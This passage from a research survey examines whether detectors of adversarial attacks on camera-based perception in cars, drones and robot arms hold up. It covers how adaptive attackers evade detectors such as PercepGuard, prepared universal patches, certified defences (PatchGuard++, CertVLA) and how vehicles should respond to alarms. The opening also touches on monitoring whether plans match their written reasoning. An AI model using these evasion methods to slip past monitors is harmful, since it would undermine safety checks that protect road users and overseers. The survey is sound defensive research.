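Among 100 cases in which the written reasoning was sound, human reviewers found 26 paths that did not match the reasoning, 7 of them unsafe, and 74 that did, 2 of them unsafe. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, since 27% of mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of matching ones. Yet even a monitor that flagged every mismatch and nothing else would interrupt 19 safe plans to stop 7 unsafe ones. The automated versions were less accurate, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall)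 between 0.65 and 0.82 for the best design. An attack detector has the same problem when it correctly flags a sticker that has not fooled the classifier.

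## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The delays and false-alarm rates calculated so far assume that the detector flags most attacked frames. Researchers have mainly shown this for attackers who don't try to evade the detector. If an adaptive attacker makes the detector miss most attacked frames, voting over more frames makes the final verdict more likely to be wrong.

### Can an attacker compute fast enough?

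Kantaros and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their tests of VisionGuard (2021) because a digital attack has to keep up with the camera's frame rate. The attacks they timed took between 0.17 seconds (FGSM) and 16 seconds (Carlini-Wagner) per ImageNet image, even though none was designed to evade the detector.

This argument would also rule out attacks that Kantaros and colleagues use to test their detector. They assume a self-driving car receives 55 frames per second, or one every 18 milliseconds. A Carlini-Wagner attack takes about 16 seconds per image, during which about 900 frames arrive, yet they list it among the attacks fast enough to use at runtime and test their detector on it. If 16 seconds is acceptable, an adaptive attack that takes 30 can't be dismissed as too slow. An 18-millisecond limit would exclude the adaptive attack, but also every ImageNet attack in their evaluation.

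The times also depend heavily on image size. The road-sign classifiers in the tests take 32-by-32-pixel images. On CIFAR-10 images of that size, FGSM needed only 1.7 milliseconds, while PGD and Carlini-Wagner needed about a second. To account for the brightening check, an attacker would also have to run the network on the brightened copy, which should roughly double the time per step. A single step would still fit easily between two frames, but it may be too crude to fool both the classifier and the detector.

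### Attacks prepared in advance

An attacker can prepare some digital attacks in advance, just as they can prepare a sticker. A universal perturbation, for example, is a single pattern of small pixel changes that the attacker computes from a collection of images and then adds unchanged to every frame. *TOG* (2020), published a year before VisionGuard (2021), describes such a pattern for object detectors. Applying it takes almost no computation during the attack.

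Universal patterns are usually weaker than patterns made for one image. According to *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), a single pattern for all video frames can still make vehicle tracking significantly worse, but most of the false objects it created were birds or chairs, which driving software often filters out. *TrackFlood* (2026) also treats a prepared pattern as more realistic for a live attack but generally weaker. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) concentrates the changes in the background and reports better results than two earlier methods.

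An attacker can also do part of the work in advance. In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) prepared a starting pattern offline and then adapted it to each image. This attack succeeded on 60% of ImageNet images at 16 frames per second and on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images at 200 frames per second.

I know of no test of such patterns against VisionGuard (2021), and a pattern that also has to pass its check might be even weaker. But an attacker with weeks to prepare can include the detector in the optimisation, so the speed argument is no reason to expect the detector to catch the pattern.

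Some digital attacks avoid slow optimisation. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from roadside camera images by covering each one with background from an earlier frame. This took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an Nvidia A100. Excluding frames for which no clean background was available, the attack hid every pedestrian from the YOLO26 object detector in 94% of attacked frames at the lower of two resolutions and in 89% at the higher one.

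That is still two to five times too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second. However, an attacker with several processors could work on several frames at once and pass the video on a fraction of a second late. The test used 191 frames sampled two seconds apart rather than a live stream. It also relied on a fixed camera. On a moving car, the background from an earlier frame would no longer line up with the current one.

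A transformation check would probably miss this attack at any speed. The edited image shows an ordinary empty road, so the object detector's output should stay the same when the image is compressed or brightened. Three forensic tools for spotting edited images did roughly as well as guessing. Hasan and colleagues suggest protecting frames cryptographically or comparing the camera with other sensors. Both seem more promising than looking for adversarial noise.

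### A poor record

Detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined, and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, so a defence that passes a weak adaptive test may still fail against a stronger attack.

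In the 2020 version of VisionGuard, Kantaros and colleagues note that attackers who know the detector can bypass both MagNet and kernel density, the two detectors they compare with VisionGuard. They concede that an attacker might bypass VisionGuard similarly, by keeping VisionGuard's score low while searching for a wrong label.

### Adaptive patches

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the patch defences in their benchmark. The attacks easily bypassed SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, but had little effect on PAD, which looks for regions that don't match their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model and its reliance on differences in content, which make it hard for an attacker to work out which change to the patch would help. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and they attribute this to the randomness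 of DIFFender's diffusion model. LGS smooths regions with sharp changes in brightness, so an attacker can evade it with a smoother patch.

This resistance shows only that one team could not optimise a patch against PAD, and a better optimisation method might succeed. The thirteen defences broken in 2020 had also passed their developers' own tests.

PAD and DIFFender are also far too slow for a moving car, while the three fastest defences, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet, were among the more vulnerable. This link between speed and vulnerability may be partly coincidence, but a large model or a long random process is both slower to run and harder to attack.

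### An umbrella that evades consistency checks

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) measured how much an adaptive attack can lower the detection rate of consistency checks. They attacked drones that follow a person and keep their distance by holding the person's bounding box at a constant size. If a pattern on an umbrella makes the tracker draw a smaller box, the drone flies closer. In physical tests, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. The best patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time.

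The table shows how often two detectors raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers. The attacker knew the tracker in every case, but only the adaptive attacker took the detector into account.

| Detector | No attack | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard checks whether an object's boxes fit its label. Here, the adaptive attacker only had to give the smaller box a person's proportions, which hardly conflicts with the attack's aim of making the drone see a person who seems farther away. The attack's average success score even rose from 54% to 57% when it also had to evade PercepGuard. In the tests by Man and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker had to make a car's box behave like a pedestrian's, and PercepGuard caught at least 86% of adaptive attacks when the attacker controlled only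 the camera.

Waiting for more frames would not help much at a detection rate of 2.8%. Even if the frames were independent, a CUSUM alarm tuned to that rate and a false alarm rate of 0.7%, with the threshold of 18.5 from the earlier example, would need about 1,000 attacked frames, or about half a minute at 30 frames per second.

VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose, did better. It raised an alarm 52% of the time for the adaptive pattern, compared with 4% for a person without an umbrella. Xie and colleagues point out that an ordinary umbrella set it off 66% of the time, so it can't reliably tell an attack from an umbrella. Where umbrellas are rare, though, a vote over several frames could catch the attack quickly, so the attack did not fully bypass VOGUES. Evading VOGUES also lowered the attack's average success score to 48%.

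VisionGuard (2024), which looks for jerky vehicle motion, raised no alarm during a simulated attack at any threshold tried, even those at which normal tracking triggered false alarms. Under this attack, the tracker's output and the drone's speed both change smoothly. The comparison used only one attacked and one normal test flight, with about 130 samples each.

The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES used recorded video with the umbrella pattern added digitally, so they don't show that a printed pattern would evade the detectors equally well. The attacks also depended on knowing the tracker. Patterns that pull the drone in continuously had an average success score of only 4% on trackers other than the one they were made for. Xie and colleagues did pull in commercial drones without knowing their software, but they did not test whether those attacks would evade a detector.

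An attacker could still learn how the tracker works by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it, and the code for PercepGuard and VisionGuard (2024) is already public.

### From detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is closely linked to recognising the object despite the attack, even though detection sounds much easier. A classifier that can raise an alarm instead of giving a label is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or raises the alarm. Tramèr showed how to turn such a robust classifier into one that never raises an alarm and is correct for all changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

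Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by up to 4. If the detector gives a label, the label is correct. If it raises an alarm, the new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of the attacked one for an image that sets off no alarm, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists because the clean picture is within range.

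The label is also certain to be correct. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\hat{x}$ the attacked one and $x'$ the image that the search finds. Then

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is still within the range where the detector is robust. Error-correcting codes work in the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

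Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$, if the detector raises an alarm whenever the classifier assigns a different label to some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input.

Neither construction could run in a car. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 4 levels in either direction gives $9^{3072}$ candidates. A search doesn't have to try them all, but no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the right image when the model is a neural network.

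Because of this inefficiency, the theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector, which would imply only a robust classifier that is far too slow to use. Detection could therefore be easier than robust classification for a machine that has to react within a tenth of a second. Tramèr doubts this helps much in practice. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time, and a shortage of training data seems to be the larger obstacle.

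The theorem is most useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr converted the error rates of 14 detectors into the accuracy of the robust classifier each would imply. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far better than the best known at the time. The table shows three methods that also appear in earlier sections.

| Detector and images | Accuracy implied by its results | Best robust classifier at the time |
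|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density, CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |

The implied accuracy figures are probably too high because most of the developers tested only fixed attacks. A developer who reports results for three named attacks has not promised protection against all others, but those results give little idea of how the detector would do against an adaptive attacker. The digital tests of VisionGuard (2021) can't be checked the same way because an AUC alone is not enough to calculate the implied accuracy.

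The proof does not extend to patches because it needs a measure of distance in which two small changes add up to a change of at most their combined size. Two small patches in opposite corners violate this condition, since a single patch covering both would have to fill most of the image. The proof therefore leaves open whether detection is much easier than correct classification for stickers and printed patches.

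### Making evasion harder

A detector can check for a feature that an attack needs to work. Jedi checks for high entropy, and Zmask checks for unusually strong activations. Zheng and colleagues found adaptive attacks ineffective against both, because a patch that suppresses these features also has less effect on the object detector. Checking for such a feature seems better than relying on a model that is merely hard to optimise against, though neither defence was strong against non-adaptive patches.

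Whether evading the detector makes an attack less successful depends on the attack as well as the detector. A designer can measure the effect by comparing the attack's success with and without the need to evade the detector, as Xie and colleagues did. They found that the umbrella attack lost no success on average when it also had to evade PercepGuard.

Another option is to randomize the detector. In the 2020 version of VisionGuard, Kantaros and colleagues propose randomly choosing the compression quality or type of alteration for each image, so that the attacker can't know which score to keep low. The AUC fell by only 2 to 5% when the attacker's assumed score was far from the true one. Kantaros and colleagues do not report how far it fell when the assumed score was close.

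They also did not test an attacker who prepares for the whole range of alterations. The robust images by Nesti and colleagues, which mostly evaded the compression check, suggest that such an attack could work. Random alterations also make it harder to choose a threshold. Under one Carlini-Wagner attack, the average score was 0.07 with light compression and 0.99 with median smoothing, so each alteration would need its own threshold.

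Combining several checks forces the attacker to satisfy all of them at once, but if the checks are weak, the combination can still be weak. VOGUES compares several networks, so Xie and colleagues attacked it by optimising one pattern against the tracker, the object detector and the pose estimator together. They succeeded only partly, because no single pattern fooled the object detector reliably across frames and videos.

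Combining checks should help more when one change to the scene can't influence all of their inputs. For instance, the version of PercepGuard that also uses the car's own speed was harder to evade when the attacker controlled the camera but not the speed sensor. Two checks on the same camera image offer less of this protection.

### A certified detector, step by step

Certified detection provides a proof that no attack within a set limit can cause an undetected error, even if the attacker knows the detector. These proofs are still limited for small changes spread over the whole image. One certified detector that Tramèr cites guaranteed a correct label or an alarm for 37% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value could change by up to 8 levels. That is close to the 39% that his theorem predicts from the best certified classifier.

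Patches are easier to handle because they leave most of the image alone. PatchGuard++, which Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal presented in 2021, protects an image classifier against one patch of a known maximum size. It uses a network in which each position on the internal feature map depends only on a small square of the image. If these squares are $r$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

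$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions in each direction. For example, with a patch 32 pixels wide, squares of 17 pixels and steps of 8 pixels, $w$ is 6. The patch can then corrupt no more than a block of 6 by 6 positions, on a map that might have 26 by 26.

PatchGuard++ blanks out one such block and computes a label and a confidence from the rest of the map. It repeats this for every possible block position, making 441 (21 × 21) predictions in this example. It raises an alarm if any prediction has a confidence above a threshold $\tau$ and a label that differs from the one for the complete map.

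To certify a test image, the designer checks that all 441 predictions on the clean version are correct and have a confidence above $\tau$. If an attacker then adds a patch of the permitted size, one of the 441 blocks covers every position the patch can affect. Blanking out that block gives the same map as blanking it out in the clean version, so the prediction is still correct and confident. If the patch has changed the label for the complete map, the two labels disagree and the alarm sounds. The proof makes no assumption about the pattern on the patch, so knowing the detector does not help the attacker.

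The guarantee holds only within the limits on patch size and number set in advance. A larger patch may extend beyond the block, and two separate patches would require blanking out two blocks at a time, which raises the number of predictions from 441 to about 97,000. Certification also requires a clean image with a known label, so a designer can state what share of a test set is certified, but the car can't tell whether a clean image of the sign ahead would have been certified. Lowering $\tau$ certifies more images but causes more false alarms.

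For a single patch, the extra computing is modest because the main part of the network runs only once. Restricting the network to small squares is a bigger drawback, since a network that can't relate distant parts of an image usually classifies less accurately.

### Certified and empirical defences compared

Two related methods protect object detectors. DetectorGuard uses a patch-robust classifier to map where objects probably are, and raises an alarm if the object detector draws no box around one. It detects attacks that hide objects, but not those that create phantom objects or change labels. ObjectSeeker divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines, masks one side of a line at a time, and runs the object detector on the rest. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of the two partial images is free of it. ObjectSeeker then adds any objects found only in the partial images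 to the detections from the full image.

Zheng and colleagues set ObjectSeeker to 30 lines. If that means 30 in each direction, with two sides per line, the object detector has to process 120 partial images for each frame. At the 23 milliseconds per image that Chen and colleagues measured for a small object detector on a Jetson NX, each frame would take about 2.8 seconds. Zheng and colleagues also say that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches.

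The comparison covers these two certified methods and nine empirical defences, which have no proof of robustness. The attack was limited to fit the certified methods' assumptions. The table shows the average precision for detecting people under the T-SEA attack.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20% | 29.83% | 43.67% | 41.04% |
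| NutNet | 87.42% | 84.04% | 86.12% | 83.57% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 80.24% | 84.74% | 81.31% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 68.91% | 71.45% | 71.03% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50% | 68.32% | 70.63% | 70.04% |
| SAC | 61.92% | 58.51% | 67.35% | 65.62% |

The certified methods trail NutNet by 12 to 19 points, although they lose less when a second patch is added. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because average precision gives no credit for an alarm, which is all that DetectorGuard was designed to provide. The T-SEA patches also target only the object detector, so NutNet and PAD were not tested against an attacker who knew about them. A fairer comparison would report each empirical defence's score under the strongest known adaptive attack alongside the share of objects that the certified methods can guarantee to protect or flag.

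## Does a good detection score make the machine safer?

Average precision and true positive rates describe single frames, but a car's software combines results from many frames before the car acts. Suppose a fake stop sign is in view for 30 frames and a detector flags 27. Its true positive rate is 90%, yet the three frames it missed may be enough to make the car brake. Now suppose a patch hides a real stop sign for 30 frames and a defence recovers the sign in only three, which is a poor score. The car may still stop in time if those three frames come early enough. The outcome also depends on what the car does after an alarm, which most detector tests leave out.

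### Cars that store signs

Many commercial cars store a sign once they recognise it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 with printed patterns meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They used three published attacks (RP2 and the later SIB and FTE) and computed each pattern on two public object detectors, because the carmakers keep their own networks secret.

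Only two of the 30 combinations across all cars and signs worked. Both were against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and each worked in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

To look for a reason, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four car models kept the detected sign in memory every time and cleared it only after passing its position, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds.

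A hiding attack on such a car has to work in every period long enough for the system to store the sign, while a fake sign needs to work in only one. Let $d$ be the distance over which the sign is recognisable, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time needed to store a sign. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ storage periods. If the attack works with probability $f$ in each, the chances of fooling the system are

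$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-f)^m$$

The full versions of these formulas allow $f$ to vary along the road, but a simple example can hold it constant. Suppose a sign is recognisable from 50 metres and the system needs one second to store it. At 50 km/h, the approach lasts 3.6 one-second periods. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each period succeeds on 68% of approaches, and a fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the system in each period succeeds on 32%.

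Wang and colleagues printed the attacks that hide stop signs, measured them outdoors on object detectors whose workings the attacker fully knew, and then calculated the effect of memory.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 did badly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, although it was almost perfect beyond 20 metres. The average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6% on object detectors that the attacker did not know. Memory instead helped fake-sign attacks. SIB's fake stop sign worked about a third as often per frame as its hiding attack, but its success rate reached 87.6% with memory.

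The formulas treat the periods as independent, so they underestimate hiding attacks whose success is correlated from one period to the next. Memory probably doesn't fully explain why so many attacks failed on the real cars, since the only car without memory resisted all six patterns it faced and the only car that was fooled has it.

The measured 6.67% may understate the risk in normal traffic because the team drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, an approach from 50 metres took about 22 seconds. The attack in the earlier example, which succeeds on 68% of approaches at 50 km/h, would succeed on only about 10% at 5 mph.

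### When an alarm helps a car with memory

A defence against hiding has to restore the sign in just one storage period, as Wang and colleagues point out, while a defence against fake signs has to work in all of them. They did not test any defences, but their model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose there are four independent periods, the attack would otherwise always work, and the defence has a 50% chance of succeeding in each period. It would restore a real sign on 94% of approaches but block a fake one on only 6%. To block a fake sign on 94% of approaches, it would need about a 98% chance of succeeding in each period.

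Better frame scores can therefore have almost no effect on the outcome. One refinement of RP2's fake stop sign raised its success from below 70% of frames to above 80%, but with memory included, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%. An improved detector could easily have as little effect on the outcome.

If an attack hides a real sign, an alarm helps only if another step, such as masking the patch, then lets the system find the sign. If an attack adds a fake sign, an alarm can help even after the system has stored the sign, provided the software can delete the entry before the car acts on it. The software has some time to do this for a fake speed limit, because the tested cars displayed a new limit only after passing the sign. It has less time for a fake stop sign, because the car has to start braking well before reaching it. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs 32 metres to stop from 50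 km/h. Deletion is also risky, because a false alarm could erase a real stop sign.

When an attack causes a sign to be mislabeled, the point at which detection matters most depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. If the software keeps the first label, the detector has to catch the attack at long range, where the sign covers few pixels. If later labels replace earlier ones, the speed limit the car displays depends on the last readings before it passes the sign.

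### What should the car do after an alarm?

Each possible response suits certain attacks and does a different kind of harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | Where it helps | Harm when the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | Phantom people and fake signs | The car disregards a real person or sign |
| Keep the last trusted reading | Short attacks that begin after a good view | The car misses a real change, such as a person stepping out |
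| Rely on another sensor | Attacks on the camera alone | The car loses sign text and traffic-light colours |
| Run a stronger model | Attacks that fool only the usual model | Perception slows down for every object |
| Slow down | Uncertain cases with room to spare | Delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
| Hand over to the driver | Slow-moving situations | Distraction, and less trust in later warnings |
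| Stop | Cases where no reading is trustworthy | A rear-end collision or a blocked lane |

Ignoring a flagged object is right if it is a phantom pedestrian but dangerous if it is a real one in a patterned shirt, so the right response depends on the kind of attack, which few detectors identify. Using the last trusted reading is safer, but that reading soon goes out of date. Even so, RACF's repaired distances raised the number of successful stops from 5 to 24 out of 30.

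Handing control to the driver often takes too long to counter an attack. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 50 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in ten seconds.

Official records suggest that unexpected braking can be dangerous. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla attributed the problem to a communication error between two onboard chips and warned of a higher risk of rear-end collisions.

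In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Drivers said the cars braked without warning at highway speed, often repeatedly in one journey. That month the agency also opened an investigation of Honda's Accord and CR-V after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. Six of the Honda complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries.

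Adversarial-input detectors did not cause these events, and complaints are allegations that don't establish the cause. The records are still useful evidence of what false braking does, whatever triggers it. If each of those 416,000 Teslas had been driven for 200 hours during the nine months, the earlier target of one false alarm per thousand hours would have allowed about 83,000 false alarms. Emergency braking on every one would be unacceptable.

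The harm from a false alarm therefore limits which response is reasonable. In the earlier example, where one sign in a million was attacked, only one flag in about 240,000 was correct. Responding to a single flag would be worthwhile only if the response did less than 1/240,000 of the harm it prevents when the flag is correct. Running another model might meet that condition, but hard braking would not. A sensible system would start with the least harmful response and slow down or stop only as evidence builds up, as long as enough distance remains.

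### Extra models on demand: AdROD

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, built a defence that runs extra models when an object disappears suspiciously. It starts from an ordinary object detector and uses small networks to turn random numbers into slight changes to its weights. If $\Theta$ is the weight matrix of one layer, the altered layer uses

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices generated from fresh random numbers. Generating thin matrices instead of a full one reduces the size of these networks from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Each altered object detector also receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled inside blocks of 4 by 4. A patch that hides a sign from one of them often fails against another. An attacker may know the whole design but cannot know the random numbers in advance.

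AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten altered object detectors on every frame, which limits a Jetson AGX Xavier, an onboard computer, to 5.4 frames per second. AdROD-II normally runs only the ordinary object detector and a tracker, at about 69 frames per second. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II runs the altered detectors one at a time until one finds it. Under attack, AdROD-II averaged 13.9 frames per second.

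In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign and approached it from 20 metres with a vehicle-mounted camera. Without a defence, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, but it succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Averaged over the approach, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

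The result is good, but a car that stores signs would probably not have needed a defence against this attack. The sign was recognisable for the first 8 metres, which take more than half a second to cover even at 50 km/h, so the car would probably have stored it before the patch took effect.

The defence did less well on video from a third-party vehicle security challenge, in which the car drove at 20 km/h and a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. For a second patch, the rates were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of video per patch. The team analysed the recordings afterwards.

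Missing a third of the frames is not necessarily dangerous. In a closed-loop simulation by Wu and colleagues, the car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. With either AdROD-I or AdROD-II, the car missed no stops at speeds from 20 to 35 km/h, while the undefended car did worse as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II missed a few because it had too little time to track the sign before losing it. AdROD-II missed more often when perception ran at only 5 to 10 frames per second.

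A false alarm in AdROD-II uses computing time instead of making the car brake, but the delay can be noticeable. If the object detector briefly reports a phantom object, AdROD-II may run all ten altered models to look for it. Each frame then takes about 0.19 seconds until the search stops.

When the team attacked AdROD-I with knowledge of its design, the attack success rate on digitally altered stop signs rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. That is encouraging, though no outside team has tried to attack the detector. AdROD-II needs to have seen the object at least once, and neither mode protects against phantom objects.

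### Robots without labels to compare

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs movements for a robot. It may not output a label or bounding box for a detector to check. A transformation check could compare the movements for an image and its altered copy, but a robot can reach for a drawer in many harmless ways, so the designer has to decide how much variation is normal.

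These models are easy to disrupt. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a single patch on one public model, OpenVLA-7B, and tried it on a related model with different training, OpenVLA-OFT. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. When they computed the patch on a model trained with real-world data, success fell only to 40.25%. They call this second setting "physical", apparently referring to the training data rather than a printed patch.

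*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the first frames of a task. It places a patch where the model's attention is strongest, then optimises the pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path as sharply as possible. The attack made 59% of LIBERO episodes fail on average with 10 frames, and 81% with 30.

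An 18-centimetre printed patch, mounted facing the camera above a real robot arm, reduced the arm's success at putting a bottle into a pot from 72% to 12%, and at moving a toy tiger between bowls from 58% to 8%. Each figure comes from 50 trials. These trials are much stronger evidence of a physical threat than a simulation.

The attacker still needs access to the model's internals and enough time to compute a patch. This took 47 to 53 seconds on a data-centre processor, while the longest LIBERO episodes last 26 seconds at 20 steps per second. The attacker would therefore usually have to watch one run and attack a later one, which is realistic for a robot that repeats the same task all day.

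Cleaning the image barely helped. JPEG compression reduced the failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring to 80.2%. A check on the arm's motion might do better, because the patch usually turned the intended movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first attacked frame. However, an adaptive attacker could drop the part of the method that bends the arm's path. Without it, and with 30 frames, the attack still made about 67% of episodes fail.

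### How late can a robot's alarm be?

Removing a patch does not return the arm to where it would have been. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the damage remains. The team, which is separate from AdROD's, ran OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO with a digital patch, removed the patch at a chosen moment, and let the same model continue on clean images for its remaining steps. They counted time from the first sustained change in the robot's movements, compared with the effect of a random patch of the same size.

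The table shows how often the robot then completed its task. All of these episodes succeeded when there was no patch.

| Patch removed after | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 75.0% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 39.3% |

To test whether larger movement errors alone could explain a lower success rate, the team also added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements. After two seconds of these errors, the robot still completed 89.9% of the LIBERO-Long tasks, or 87.0% when the errors all pointed in one direction. The optimised patch evidently leads the robot into situations that are especially hard to recover from, though the experiments do not show why.

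The permitted detection delay therefore depends on the task and on how many failures the designer accepts. To keep recovery above 90% on LIBERO-Goal, the detector must raise the alarm and the robot must respond within about 0.4 seconds. On LIBERO-Long, even an immediate response would not achieve that recovery rate. The 0.7-second delay in the earlier CUSUM example would reduce recovery to roughly two thirds on LIBERO-Long and three quarters on LIBERO-Goal.

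A fast detector can save more tasks than a slower, more accurate one. Suppose one detector catches 80% of attacks on LIBERO-Goal after 0.4 seconds and another catches 99% after two seconds. If every alarm leads to the removal of the patch, the first saves about 75% of the tasks and the second only 39%. Voting over a longer window also delays the alarm. OpenVLA-OFT takes in a new image every 0.4 seconds, so a vote over three images takes 0.8 seconds. A detector that checks every camera frame could collect three votes much sooner.

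A detector that finds the patch itself could gain more time. On LIBERO-Long, the patch typically began to affect the movements almost three seconds into the episode. On LIBERO-Goal, the effect appeared at the first moment the team checked, so the detector would not gain that extra time.

A robot often cannot remove the patch, so Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on that helps the model act correctly while the patch is still visible. On LIBERO-Long, the robot completed 47.4% of tasks when the add-on started after 0.4 seconds, 20.5% when it started after two seconds, and 7.7% without it. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results, so the delay mattered more than the choice of method.

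These deadlines come from simulator tests of one kind of patch. Every failure in those tests happened because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace, so a robot with more time might recover more often. But a real arm could knock over a glass within the first half-second. Stopping is usually safer for an arm at a table than for a car in traffic, but the arm has to stop before it causes damage.

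### Certifying movements

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapted certified patch defences to robot movements. Like PatchGuard++, their method uses a set of masks, at least one of which covers any patch up to a given size, but it masks the camera image itself. For each mask $i$, the model computes a movement $A_i$. The method then adds every second mask $j$ in turn, computes the new movement $A_{ij}$, and checks how far it differs:

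$$R_i = \max_j \frac{\text{dist}(A_{ij}, A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $Q_{ij}$ is a high but normal difference for that pair of masks on clean images, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $R_i$ is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out $A_i$ and the method certifies it. One of the second masks must have covered the patch completely, so $A_i$ is close to a movement that the patch could not have influenced. This holds even against an adaptive attacker.

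The certificate covers only the consistency of the robot's movements. A robot can move consistently and still drop the bowl, so the certificate implies task success only if we also assume that movements this close to the masked predictions are good enough to complete the task.

In simulation with patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks, all with a certificate for every movement. π0 completed 83.5% but had full certificates for only 61.75%. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with the patch and CertVLA. Only three of those six had full certificates. The increase from four to six successes could easily be due to chance.

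Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that up to half of clean episodes might go uncertified. If a missing certificate triggered an alarm, the robot could raise false alarms in up to half of its ordinary tasks. A looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let the certified movements stray further from the masked ones.

Computing power is another obstacle. With 64 masks, one of the tested settings, a certified movement needs at least 66 runs of the model, and the worst case needs more than 4,000. Doing 66 runs one after another in the 0.4 seconds between OpenVLA-OFT's decisions would leave about 6 milliseconds for each, which is unrealistic for a model with seven billion parameters. Running them in parallel would be faster but would require far more hardware than most robots carry.

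### What the law requires

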